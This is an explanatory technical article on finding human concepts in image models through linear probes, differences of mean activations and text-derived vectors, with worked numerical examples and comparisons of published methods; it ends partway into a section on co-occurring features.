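# Representing concepts in vision networks: linear probes, averaged activations and text-derived vectors

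## What does it mean to find a concept inside an image model?

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input and produces an output such as a label ("zebra") or a compact description for comparing the picture with others. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, search these numbers for traces of concepts that people have words for, such as "striped" or "car".

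An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one image. A *concept vector*, which many papers call a concept activation vector (CAV), is a direction in the space of these lists that researchers take to represent a human concept. Finding a concept in a model usually means finding a direction along which activations for images with the concept tend to lie further out than those for images without it. Such a direction shows that information about the concept is available at that layer in a simple form. Researchers need a separate test to determine whether the model uses that information.

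### From a photograph to an activation

A photograph of a zebra might be scaled to 224 pixels on each side. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. It transforms them in a sequence of steps called layers, each working on the output of the one before.

In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map, or channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, later layers have a coarser grid of positions but more channels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists 28 × 28 positions with 512 channels partway through the network, 14 × 14 with 1,024 later on, and 7 × 7 with 2,048 near the end.

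There are two common ways to turn such a block into a single list. One is to flatten it, as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) does. This keeps each pattern's position in the picture and gives 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers for the last block. The other is to pool each channel over the grid, for instance by averaging, which leaves 2,048 numbers but discards the positions. Alain and Bengio pooled their ResNet-50 activations, partly because a classifier with too many inputs can fit its training images by chance.

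The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels, so the zebra photograph gives 196 patches when P is 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. The network then adds to each token a vector that encodes the patch's position. Whereas convolution builds the closeness of neighbouring pixels into every layer, the transformer's attention layers let every token draw on every other token, and the network has to learn most spatial relations from data.

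Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra token, the class token, in front of the patches. It corresponds to no part of the picture, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Some models average the final tokens instead. Both methods produce one vector per image. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use this image vector for all comparisons in *SWORDBENCH*, their benchmark of concept vectors, so they don't have to choose a layer or token.

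Inside the network, the choice of layer matters a lot. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the activations of each ResNet-50 stage to predict the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The probe was wrong 99% of the time on raw pixels, 76% at the end of the 28 × 28 stage, 51% at the end of the 14 × 14 stage and 31% at the end of the last stage. The error falls because deeper layers represent the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They can't add information about the photograph, since they are computed from its pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside the raw code of the same image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the picture.

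### The models that recur

ResNet is the oldest of the models that recur in this literature. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a design whose layers learn corrections to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The standard version was trained on ImageNet's images and class labels and has no text encoder (a network that turns words into vectors).

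CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presents SigLIP, which also learns from image–text pairs but scores each pair separately, without comparing it against all the others in the batch. Models trained in this way are *text-aligned*, whatever their architecture. For example, *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) studies CLIP image encoders built as ResNets and others built as vision transformers.

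Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) assembled 142 million images and trained DINOv2 on them without captions, labels or other metadata. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of itself, when the two receive different crops of the same image. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The successor model in *DINOv3* (2025) also learns from images alone. *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of vision models on ultrasound scans, gives the size of DINOv3's training set as 1.689 billion images.

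Oquab and colleagues argue that training with captions limits what an image model retains, because a caption only approximates what is in the picture. But Crabbé and colleagues found that CLIP models encode more human concepts in their last layer than the same architectures trained on ImageNet labels. Both can be true, because a caption leaves out much of the picture but what it includes is something people have words for. Crabbé and colleagues did not test DINOv2, which is trained only on images, so their result doesn't settle how training with captions compares with image-only training.

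### Reading a direction

Suppose a layer had three neurons instead of 768. The zebra photograph produces the activation a = (2, 1, 2), and the concept vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). This vector has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

The *dot product* multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. Since v has length 1, this number is also the *projection* of a onto v, which is how far the activation extends in the "striped" direction. For a photograph of a plain grey horse with the activation b = (0, 2, 1), the projection is only 0.8.

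*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions matter. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. The length of a is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and its cosine similarity with v is 2.8 / 3 = 0.93. For the horse it is 0.8 / 2.24 = 0.36. If every number in a doubled, the projection would double to 5.6, but the cosine similarity would stay at 0.93. Cosine similarity can also be used to compare two concept vectors. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" in a ResNet-50. This is high for two different objects, but unsurprising because sinks and toilets are often in the same room.

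To test how well a direction detects a concept, researchers project images labelled as containing the concept (*positive examples*) and images labelled as lacking it (*negative examples*) onto the direction. They usually summarise the results with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three striped images score 2.8, 1.9 and 0.6 and three plain ones score 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, the striped image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

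### Early history: from neurons to directions

A single neuron is also a direction. In the example above, the first neuron corresponds to the vector (1, 0, 0). So the choice between neurons and directions depends on whether one neuron can represent a concept well enough or whether the concept needs a weighted mixture of several.

Alain and Bengio (2016) did not address this question with their probes. They thought of them as thermometers placed along the network, and mostly used them to predict the network's own classes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the units of convolutional networks one at a time, where a unit is one channel. They built Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they enlarged the activation map to the size of the labelled image, kept the places where the activation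 was in the unit's top 0.5%, and compared them with the labelled region. The score was the area where the two regions overlapped divided by the total area they covered. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, a low threshold.

They then randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer. Undoing the rotation afterwards would leave the network's output unchanged, so the rotated layer is just as good for classification. Even so, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that neurons match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, but it doesn't show that a neuron detects a concept better than a direction chosen for that concept.

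In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with weighted combinations of units. They also used Broden, and for each concept they learned a weight for every unit in a layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The weighted combination marked out the concept's region at least as well as the best single unit for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. When the task was to say whether the concept occurred anywhere in the image, the combination did at least as well for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. Most of the exceptions seem to be due to a shortage of data, since 103 of the 133 failures on this second task in the fifth layer involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images. Concepts also shared units, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

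Fong and Vedaldi argue that this should happen because a layer has only a few hundred channels, while describing a complex scene can take many more concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so. The hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have channels is called superposition.

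The vector for a concept depends on the task used to learn it, even within the same layer of the same network. In *Net2Vec*, when the weights were learned for outlining regions, the nearest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. When they were learned for classifying whole images, the nearest concept was "muzzle", at 0.73.

The term "concept activation vector" comes from a 2018 conference paper by Kim and colleagues. In place of the network's own classes, they used any concept that a user could illustrate with example images, in some experiments as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. To check a vector, they sorted other images by cosine similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Kim and colleagues present this as support for the vector, and also as a way to expose biases in the example images. Both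 readings seem fair, since chief executives wear pinstripes in photographs, but pinstripes have nothing to do with running a company.

Researchers have recently challenged the case against neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its founding examples, among them an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Most of the follow-up work concerns language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.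 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons have one dominant role, though some are genuinely mixed. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number.

Even if Cammarata is right about image models, directions are still useful to somebody who wants a vector for "car". Cammarata says that a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds, so "car" in the larger network is a combination of neurons. But a direction can mix several concepts. Crabbé and colleagues examined the main directions that CLIP's classifier uses and found that each carried between 3 and 16 Broden concepts on average, depending on the model.

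### Where concept vectors come from and what they are for

Researchers obtain a concept vector in one of three ways. They can train a linear classifier to separate positive from negative examples of the concept and use its weights as a *probe vector*. They can average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other to get the *difference of means*. Or they can pass the concept's name through the text encoder of a text-aligned model to get a *text-derived vector*, which requires no labelled images.

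The simplest use of a concept vector is to detect the concept in a new image by projecting the image's activation onto the vector and checking whether the score is high. A second use is to measure whether a model relies on the concept. Kim and colleagues take a network that recognises zebras, move an activation a tiny step along the "striped" vector, and check whether the zebra score rises. Unlike detection, this tests what the later layers do with the information.

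The third use is to remove a concept, for instance when a classifier depends on something irrelevant to its task. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the projection from the activation. For the zebra photograph this gives (2, 1, 2) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose projection onto "striped" is zero. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation.

A vector that detects a concept well may be poor for removing it or measuring its effect. Suppose most of the striped examples are zebras on grassland. A vector that partly points towards "grass" will then detect stripes better on similar photographs, because grass is a real clue there. Removing that vector would also remove grass, including from photographs that never had stripes. Zaigrajew and colleagues call the accuracy lost on images without the concept *collateral damage*. In their tests, a linear support vector machine,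 one of the standard classifiers for making probe vectors, separated positive from negative examples very well but still caused some collateral damage. Measurement is also affected, because if a step along the vector adds both grass and stripes, either could be responsible for a rise in the zebra score.

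## How is a concept vector computed from labelled images?

Training a probe and averaging activations start from the same material, and the recipes differ in only one step:

1. Choose n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative images.
2. Run each image through the network and record its activation **a** at one layer.
3. Turn the two groups of activations into one vector **w**, either by fitting a linear classifier or by subtracting the averages.
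4. Divide **w** by its length ‖w‖ to get the unit vector **v**.

### Choosing the images

The groups are usually small. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 images of each kind. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) used 60 and recommends at least that many positive examples, because accuracy in three networks stayed high when more than 60 were used. A model can also supply the labels instead of people. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) takes them from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which scores how well each image matches the concept's name.

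Kim and colleagues mostly used random photographs as negative examples, but they also proposed using images of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped". With these negatives, the vector separates stripes from other textures rather than from images in general. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, similarly takes its negatives from regions that show other concepts, but computes the vector as a difference of means.

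Negatives can be random photographs, so it is easy to collect as many of them as positives. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that extreme imbalance makes accuracy misleading, because when nearly all the images are negatives, a classifier that labels every image negative is nearly always right.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared two kinds of negative examples for chest X-rays. X-rays whose radiology reports explicitly ruled out the concept gave lower accuracy than random X-rays. They suspect a sampling problem. Radiologists may mention the absence of a finding mainly when they had some reason to look for it, which would make these negatives unusually hard to tell from positives.

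### Fitting a probe

A linear classifier computes a score s = w·a + b and predicts that the concept is present if s is above zero. The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary in activation space, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the positive examples. The bias b shifts the boundary without turning it, so it isn't part of the concept vector. Classifying images with the unit vector w/‖w‖ requires dividing b by ‖w‖ too, so that the boundary stays in the same place.

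Give each positive example the label t = +1 and each negative example t = −1. The three common classifiers each add up a different loss over the images and look for the **w** and b that make the total small:

| Classifier | Loss for one image | When the loss is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−ts)) | Never, though it shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side |
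| Support vector machine (SVM) | max(0, 1 − ts) | When the score is on the correct side and at least 1 from zero |
| Ridge regression | (t − s)² | Only when the score equals the label |

SVMs and ridge regression also add a penalty, λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the bias is normally exempt. Adding a penalty like this is called regularisation, and it is optional in logistic regression. The lasso instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original software from Kim's group uses an SVM by default and also offers logistic regression with a penalty.

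### Why the images leave the direction open

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. This follows from the number of dimensions, so it is not evidence that the network represents all 148 concepts.

Suppose we want a **w** for which w·a equals +1 for each positive example and −1 for each negative one. With 100 examples, this gives 100 equations, and there are as many unknowns as the activation has numbers, which is 100,352 in the last block of ResNet-50. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are, with 100,252 dimensions of freedom left over. Even if we assigned the labels by tossing a coin, we could separate the groups perfectly. This is why a random set of images also produces a concept vector, as Kim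 and colleagues warn, and why only accuracy on images outside the training set is informative.

Vectors that separate the same images can weight the neurons differently. Take the three-neuron layer from the previous section, with the zebra at (2, 1, 2) and the plain grey horse at (0, 2, 1), and add a striped shirt at (2, 3, 4) and a plain shirt at (1, 2, 1). The vector (0, −1, 1) gives both striped images a score of 1 and both plain images a score of −1. The vector (1, −1, 1) also separates them, giving the striped images 3 and 3 and the plain ones −1 and 0. But the first vector gives the first neuron no weight, while the second gives it as much weight as the third neuron.

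Many directions fit the images perfectly, so the result depends on the loss, the penalty and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). An SVM with a weak penalty finds the direction with the widest gap between the groups. Any separating vector can be made long enough to bring the loss to zero, so the penalty favours the shortest separating **w** that keeps every score at least 1 from zero. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest vector has the widest gap. In the example, this is the direction (1, −1, 1), with a gap of 1.73, compared with 1.41 for (0, −1, 1).

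Logistic regression without a penalty has no best **w** when the groups are separable. An image with a score of 2 on the correct side has a loss of 0.13. Doubling **w** and b reduces this to 0.02, and doubling them again reduces it further. The weights therefore grow until the software stops, so only their direction is usable.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time, moves towards the same widest-gap direction as the SVM. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reaches a different direction. They compared the two using the same images and loss, on activations taken before the network sets negative values to zero. Gradient descent gave weights with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while Adam gave a distribution with two separate peaks. Adding a penalty would make a single **w**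 the best, but the result would depend on the choice of λ. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty, because using one means assuming a distribution for the concept weights, which is unknown.

### Averaging the activations

The positive examples have mean activation μ⁺, and the negative examples have mean activation μ⁻. In the example, μ⁺ = (2, 2, 3) and μ⁻ = (0.5, 2, 1).

The raw mean, μ⁺, is the simplest candidate, but it is a poor concept vector. In the example, the second neuron averages 2 for both striped and plain images, so its average doesn't distinguish them, yet the raw mean gives it as much weight as the first neuron. The same problem occurs in real networks, where each activation is the sum of a part that all images share and a part specific to the image. Averaging cancels much of the image-specific part but leaves the shared part unchanged. Many layers also set negative values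 to zero, so no neuron's average can be negative, and the raw means of unrelated concepts tend to point in similar directions. In the example, the raw means of the striped and plain images have a cosine similarity of 0.85.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) does this for the activations of words, subtracting the mean over 100 baseline words. For images there are two common choices:

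- FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the global mean μ of all the images, positive and negative. In the example μ = (1.25, 2, 2), which gives (0.75, 0, 1).
- The difference of means subtracts μ⁻, which gives (1.5, 0, 2).

Both have the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), the "striped" vector from the previous section. The second neuron now has no weight.

An average has no bias term, so it needs a threshold to classify images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues project both means onto **v** and use the midpoint as the threshold, which they found gave the highest accuracy. In the example, the means project to 3.6 and 1.1, so the threshold is 2.35. The zebra (2.8) and the striped shirt (4.4) are above it, and the horse (0.8) and the plain shirt (1.4) are below it. When **v** is a difference of means, this rule assigns each image to the closer mean.

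FastCAV puts its threshold at the projection of the global mean. If the two groups are the same size, this is midway between their means. But with 60 positive and 540 negative examples, it is only a tenth of the way from the negative mean to the positive one, so many negative images could be classified as positive.

### One direction under several names

The literature presents several of these methods as distinct, but some of them always give the same unit vector.

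*Pattern-CAV and the difference of means.* *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced pattern-CAV. It fits a separate regression for each neuron, predicting the neuron's activation from the label, whereas a probe predicts the label from all the neurons together. The slopes of these regressions make up the concept vector. Each slope is the covariance of the neuron's activation and the label, divided by the variance of the label.

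Let t be 1 for positive and 0 for negative examples, and let p be the share of positive ones. The mean label is p and the mean activation is pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

pμ⁺ − p(pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The variance of the label is p(1 − p), so the slope is μ⁺ − μ⁻. With labels of +1 and −1, the slope would be half as long but point in the same direction.

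*FastCAV and the difference of means.* The global mean is (n⁺μ⁺ + n⁻μ⁻)/(n⁺ + n⁻). Subtracting it from μ⁺ gives

μ⁺ − μ = n⁻/(n⁺ + n⁻) × (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the factor is one half when the groups are of equal size. With nine times as many negatives as positives, it is 0.9. Step 4 of the recipe removes the factor, so FastCAV is a difference of means with a different threshold. The idea predates both names, and Wenkmann and Garreau trace the difference of means to a 2019 dissertation by T. Martin.

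*Ridge regression and the difference of means.* Schnoor and colleagues also show that ridge regression approaches the same vector as the penalty grows. Let **A** be the table of activations with one row per image, after subtracting the global mean, and **t** the list of labels. Ridge regression has the exact solution

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀt

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix AᵀA records how the neurons vary together. If λ is much larger than anything in it, the bracket is nearly λI, and **w** is nearly Aᵀt/λ. For n images in two equal groups, Aᵀt is the sum of the positive activations minus the sum of the negative ones, or n/2 × (μ⁺ − μ⁻). The penalty shrinks the vector towards zero, but its direction settles on the difference of means. The four-image example shows the movement:

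| λ | Unit vector from ridge regression | Cosine similarity to the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −0.71, 0.71) | 0.57 |
| 1 | (0.57, −0.46, 0.68) | 0.89 |
| 10 | (0.63, −0.13, 0.76) | 0.99 |
| 100 | (0.61, −0.02, 0.80) | 1.00 |

A ridge probe with a large penalty λ is practically an average, so papers that compare "a probe" with "an average" without giving λ leave out important information about how much the two methods differ.

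Schmalwasser and colleagues also argue that the difference of means is equivalent to the SVM's vector under certain assumptions. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, gives Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. If all neurons vary equally and independently, Σ only rescales the vector, which then points along the difference of means. According to an older result, an SVM matches Fisher's discriminant computed on the support vectors, the images that determine the SVM's boundary. In high dimensions, most images are support vectors, including 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones in the last layer of ResNet-50. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but Schmalwasser and colleagues themselves call these strong. In real layers, neurons vary together, so the SVM's vector and the difference of means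 point in different directions.

### Speed and stability

Averaging is faster than training an SVM by gradient descent because it needs only one pass over the activations, while the SVM needs many passes of similar work. Schmalwasser and colleagues timed both methods on eight networks trained for ImageNet classification, using 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random images for each vector. The averaging method, FastCAV, was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster, with similar accuracy. In the last layer before classification, computing one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8 for ResNet-50, and 6 seconds instead of 252 for EVA-02-L/14, a large vision transformer with 1,049,600 numbers in that layer.

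The speedup comes from averaging, so any difference-of-means method should have it. Its size depends on which method FastCAV is compared with. In a smaller comparison on ResNet-50, FastCAV took 0.016 seconds per vector, ridge regression 0.31, the SVM 2.9 and logistic regression 8.4. FastCAV was therefore about 20 times faster than ridge regression.

Fourteen seconds is acceptable for a single concept, but the time difference matters when a study needs thousands of vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues followed texture concepts through 90 rounds of training a ResNet-50. In each round, they computed vectors at four depths, using 100 sets of random negatives at each depth, for a total of 36,000 vectors per concept.

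Averaged vectors also change less when the random negative images change. In the last layer of ResNet-50, FastCAV vectors computed from the same concept images and different random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.82. For SVM vectors the average was 0.19, partly because the training procedure was itself random. Many directions can separate the concept images from the random ones, so training on new negatives can produce a very different vector.

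Using more random images as negatives makes the vectors from both methods more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau define a vector's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries, and show that it falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They recommend the difference of means with as many random images as computing time allows, because it was the most stable method for a given computing time in their comparison, which used tabular data.

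But they treat the positive examples as fixed. Schnoor and colleagues let both groups vary, and give the covariance of the difference of means as Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻, where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positive and negative groups and n⁺ and n⁻ are their sizes. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term, so even a million random images don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 striped ones.

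### Pooling over image positions

Step 2 of the recipe doesn't specify whether to flatten the activation or pool it over image positions. In a convolutional network, a concept vector for flattened activations has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so a wheel pattern can be evidence for "car" in the lower left of the image and against it in the upper right.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that pooling is equivalent to requiring the same weight for a channel at every position. If channel c has the weight α_c everywhere, then

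v·a = Σ_c α_c × (sum of channel c over all positions)

so it is enough to record one sum per channel. Using the average over positions instead of the sum makes no difference to the unit vector of a difference of means. For that vector it also doesn't matter whether one pools the activations before averaging or pools the finished vector. A probe has to be trained again on the pooled activations, because the best weights under the restriction are not generally the pooled version of the best weights without it. Taking the maximum over positions gives yet another vector, one that should depend less on the size of the object.

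Pooling assumes that the network represents a concept the same way wherever it occurs in an image. This is reasonable for objects and textures in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' tests, pooling raised the accuracy of logistic probes on new images from 82.9% to 84.8%, and that of the difference of means from 80.4% to 82.3%. The flattened probe for "building" relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a sign of open sky, and pooling reduced this reliance. The assumption fails for concepts that involve position, such as "object on the left". Averaging can also weaken the signal from small objects, since an object that fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid contributes only 1/49 of the average.

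Even after pooling, many different directions can separate the labelled images. Pooling the last block of ResNet-50 leaves 2,048 weights to fit, far more than 100 images can determine.

With vision transformers, the same choice is between flattening all the tokens and using either the class token alone or an average of the patch tokens. Schmalwasser and colleagues flattened all 197 tokens of a "Base" model, which gives 151,296 numbers instead of 768. The assumption about position is less natural here than in a convolutional network, because every token carries information about its position.

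## Why do a probe and an average of the same images point in different directions?

More labelled images would narrow the range of directions a probe can take, but the probe vector still wouldn't match the difference of means. Training sets a probe's weights so that all the neurons together predict the label as accurately as possible. The difference of means measures how far each neuron's average activation shifts between the two groups of images, regardless of the other neurons.

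We can measure how far off either vector is by comparing it with the *reference direction*, the change in activation when someone adds only the concept to an image. Any other variation in the activations, whether from noise, lighting or other objects, is a *distractor*, in the broad sense used by Pahde and colleagues. A distractor that is equally common with and without the concept can tilt a probe, but it cancels out of an average over enough images. One that tends to occur with the concept ends up in the average, and usually in the probe as well.

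### A probe tilts to cancel distractors

In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, the first responds to stripes and bright light, and the second responds only to bright light. Adding stripes raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the reference direction is (1, 0). Within each group of photographs, striped and plain, each neuron's activation has a variance of 1, and the two activations have a correlation of 0.8 because light affects both neurons.

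Striped photographs are no brighter on average than plain ones, so the difference of means is (1, 0). It is a mediocre detector, because stripes and sunshine can both raise the first neuron's value. Sunshine also raises the second neuron's value but stripes don't, so a good classifier subtracts part of the second value from the first.

Fisher's linear discriminant gives the right amount. It is the best possible classifier when both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. Here Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so

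w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

This vector points about 39 degrees away from the reference direction, but it is the better detector. With the score a₁ − 0.8a₂, the group averages are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. A threshold halfway between the averages is 0.5 from each, or 0.83 standard deviations, and classifies about 80% of images correctly. With the difference of means, the standard deviation is 1 and the accuracy is 69%.

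Stripes have no effect on the second neuron, even though its probe weight is −0.8. Because that weight is negative, moving an activation along the probe vector lowers the second neuron's value, so the activation comes to resemble that of a darker, more striped photograph.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs also favour a tilted vector when a distractor runs diagonally to the concept. The tilt disappears when the distractor runs parallel to the concept or at a right angle to it. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and 100 further distractors, the averaged vector stayed close to the reference direction, while the SVM vector did not. But the researchers generated the distractors independently of the labels, so the average was bound to stay close.

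The two vectors can differ even when neurons are uncorrelated. Suppose stripes raise each of two uncorrelated neurons by 1, and both neurons have a variance of 1. The probe and the difference of means then both point along (1, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 1), which is correct because stripes now raise that neuron by 10. The probe becomes (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the weight on that neuron now produces the same score. The two vectors are then 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues prove that an unpenalised logistic probe changes in this way, and they point out that researchers seldom rescale activations before training one.

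### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before researchers applied concept vectors to image models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from many measurements, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A probe vector is a filter, and a difference of means is a pattern. They warn that a classifier's weights can mislead a surgeon who reads them as a map of a brain function's location, because the weights can be large in places unrelated to the function and small in places involved in it.

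In one of their examples, two brain states differ by 3 units in the first channel and not at all in the second. Because of how the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier has weights (1, 2), giving the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the brain state, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The weight that cancels noise is positive here and negative in the stripes example, so you can't identify such a weight by its sign.

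Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into its pattern. If Σₐ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, both groups together, and s = w·a is the probe's score, then

pattern = Σₐw / Var(s)

Dividing by the variance of s changes only the vector's length. In the stripes example with groups of equal size, the first neuron has a total variance of 1.25, because the gap between the groups adds 0.25. For w = (1, −0.8), this gives Σₐw = (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0), which points in the reference direction again. Each entry of Σₐw is the covariance between one neuron and the score, so computing it doesn't require the whole matrix. Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because sources without a relevant signal also receive nonzero raw weights.

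For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the converted vector is exactly the difference of means, so averaging gives the same result without a probe. For other probes the conversion can go wrong. Ridge regression with a very large penalty already points along the difference of means, which is (1, 0) in the stripes example. Converting it gives (1.25, 0.8), which is 33 degrees off, on the opposite side from the unpenalised probe. The formula returns the pattern of whatever the score measures, and this probe's score still depends a good deal on the light. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the signal the filter, here the probe, extracts.

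They also argue against making the filter readable by forcing most of its weights to zero, as the lasso does, because a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and one with many can extract a signal present in only one. They often found that filters differed considerably between recordings of the same person in the same session, while patterns stayed relatively stable. This fits the finding of Schmalwasser and colleagues that averaged vectors change much less than SVM vectors when the random negative images change.

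Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, place both vectors on one scale. They give each direction a *predictivity*, the squared correlation between the projections and the label, and a *variance*, which is how much the activations vary along it. A least-squares probe has the highest predictivity of any direction. The difference of means has the highest product of predictivity and variance. In the stripes example, with equal groups:

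| Direction | Predictivity | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, (1, −0.8) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The probe predicts the label better by using a direction in which the activations barely vary. Multiplying the probe by the activations' covariance matrix raised to a power γ gives a family of vectors, where γ = 0 gives the probe and γ = 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows further, the vector turns towards the direction in which the activations vary most, regardless of the labels.

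Fel and colleagues tried this family on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background always matched the kind of bird during training. They trained classifiers on DINOv2 activations and penalised them for relying on the background direction. At γ = 0, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. This accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference of means therefore worked well, as did a broad range of vectors near it.

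### An average absorbs whatever co-occurs

Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the images used to compute the vector. A deliberately balanced set would meet this condition, but ordinary photographs rarely do.

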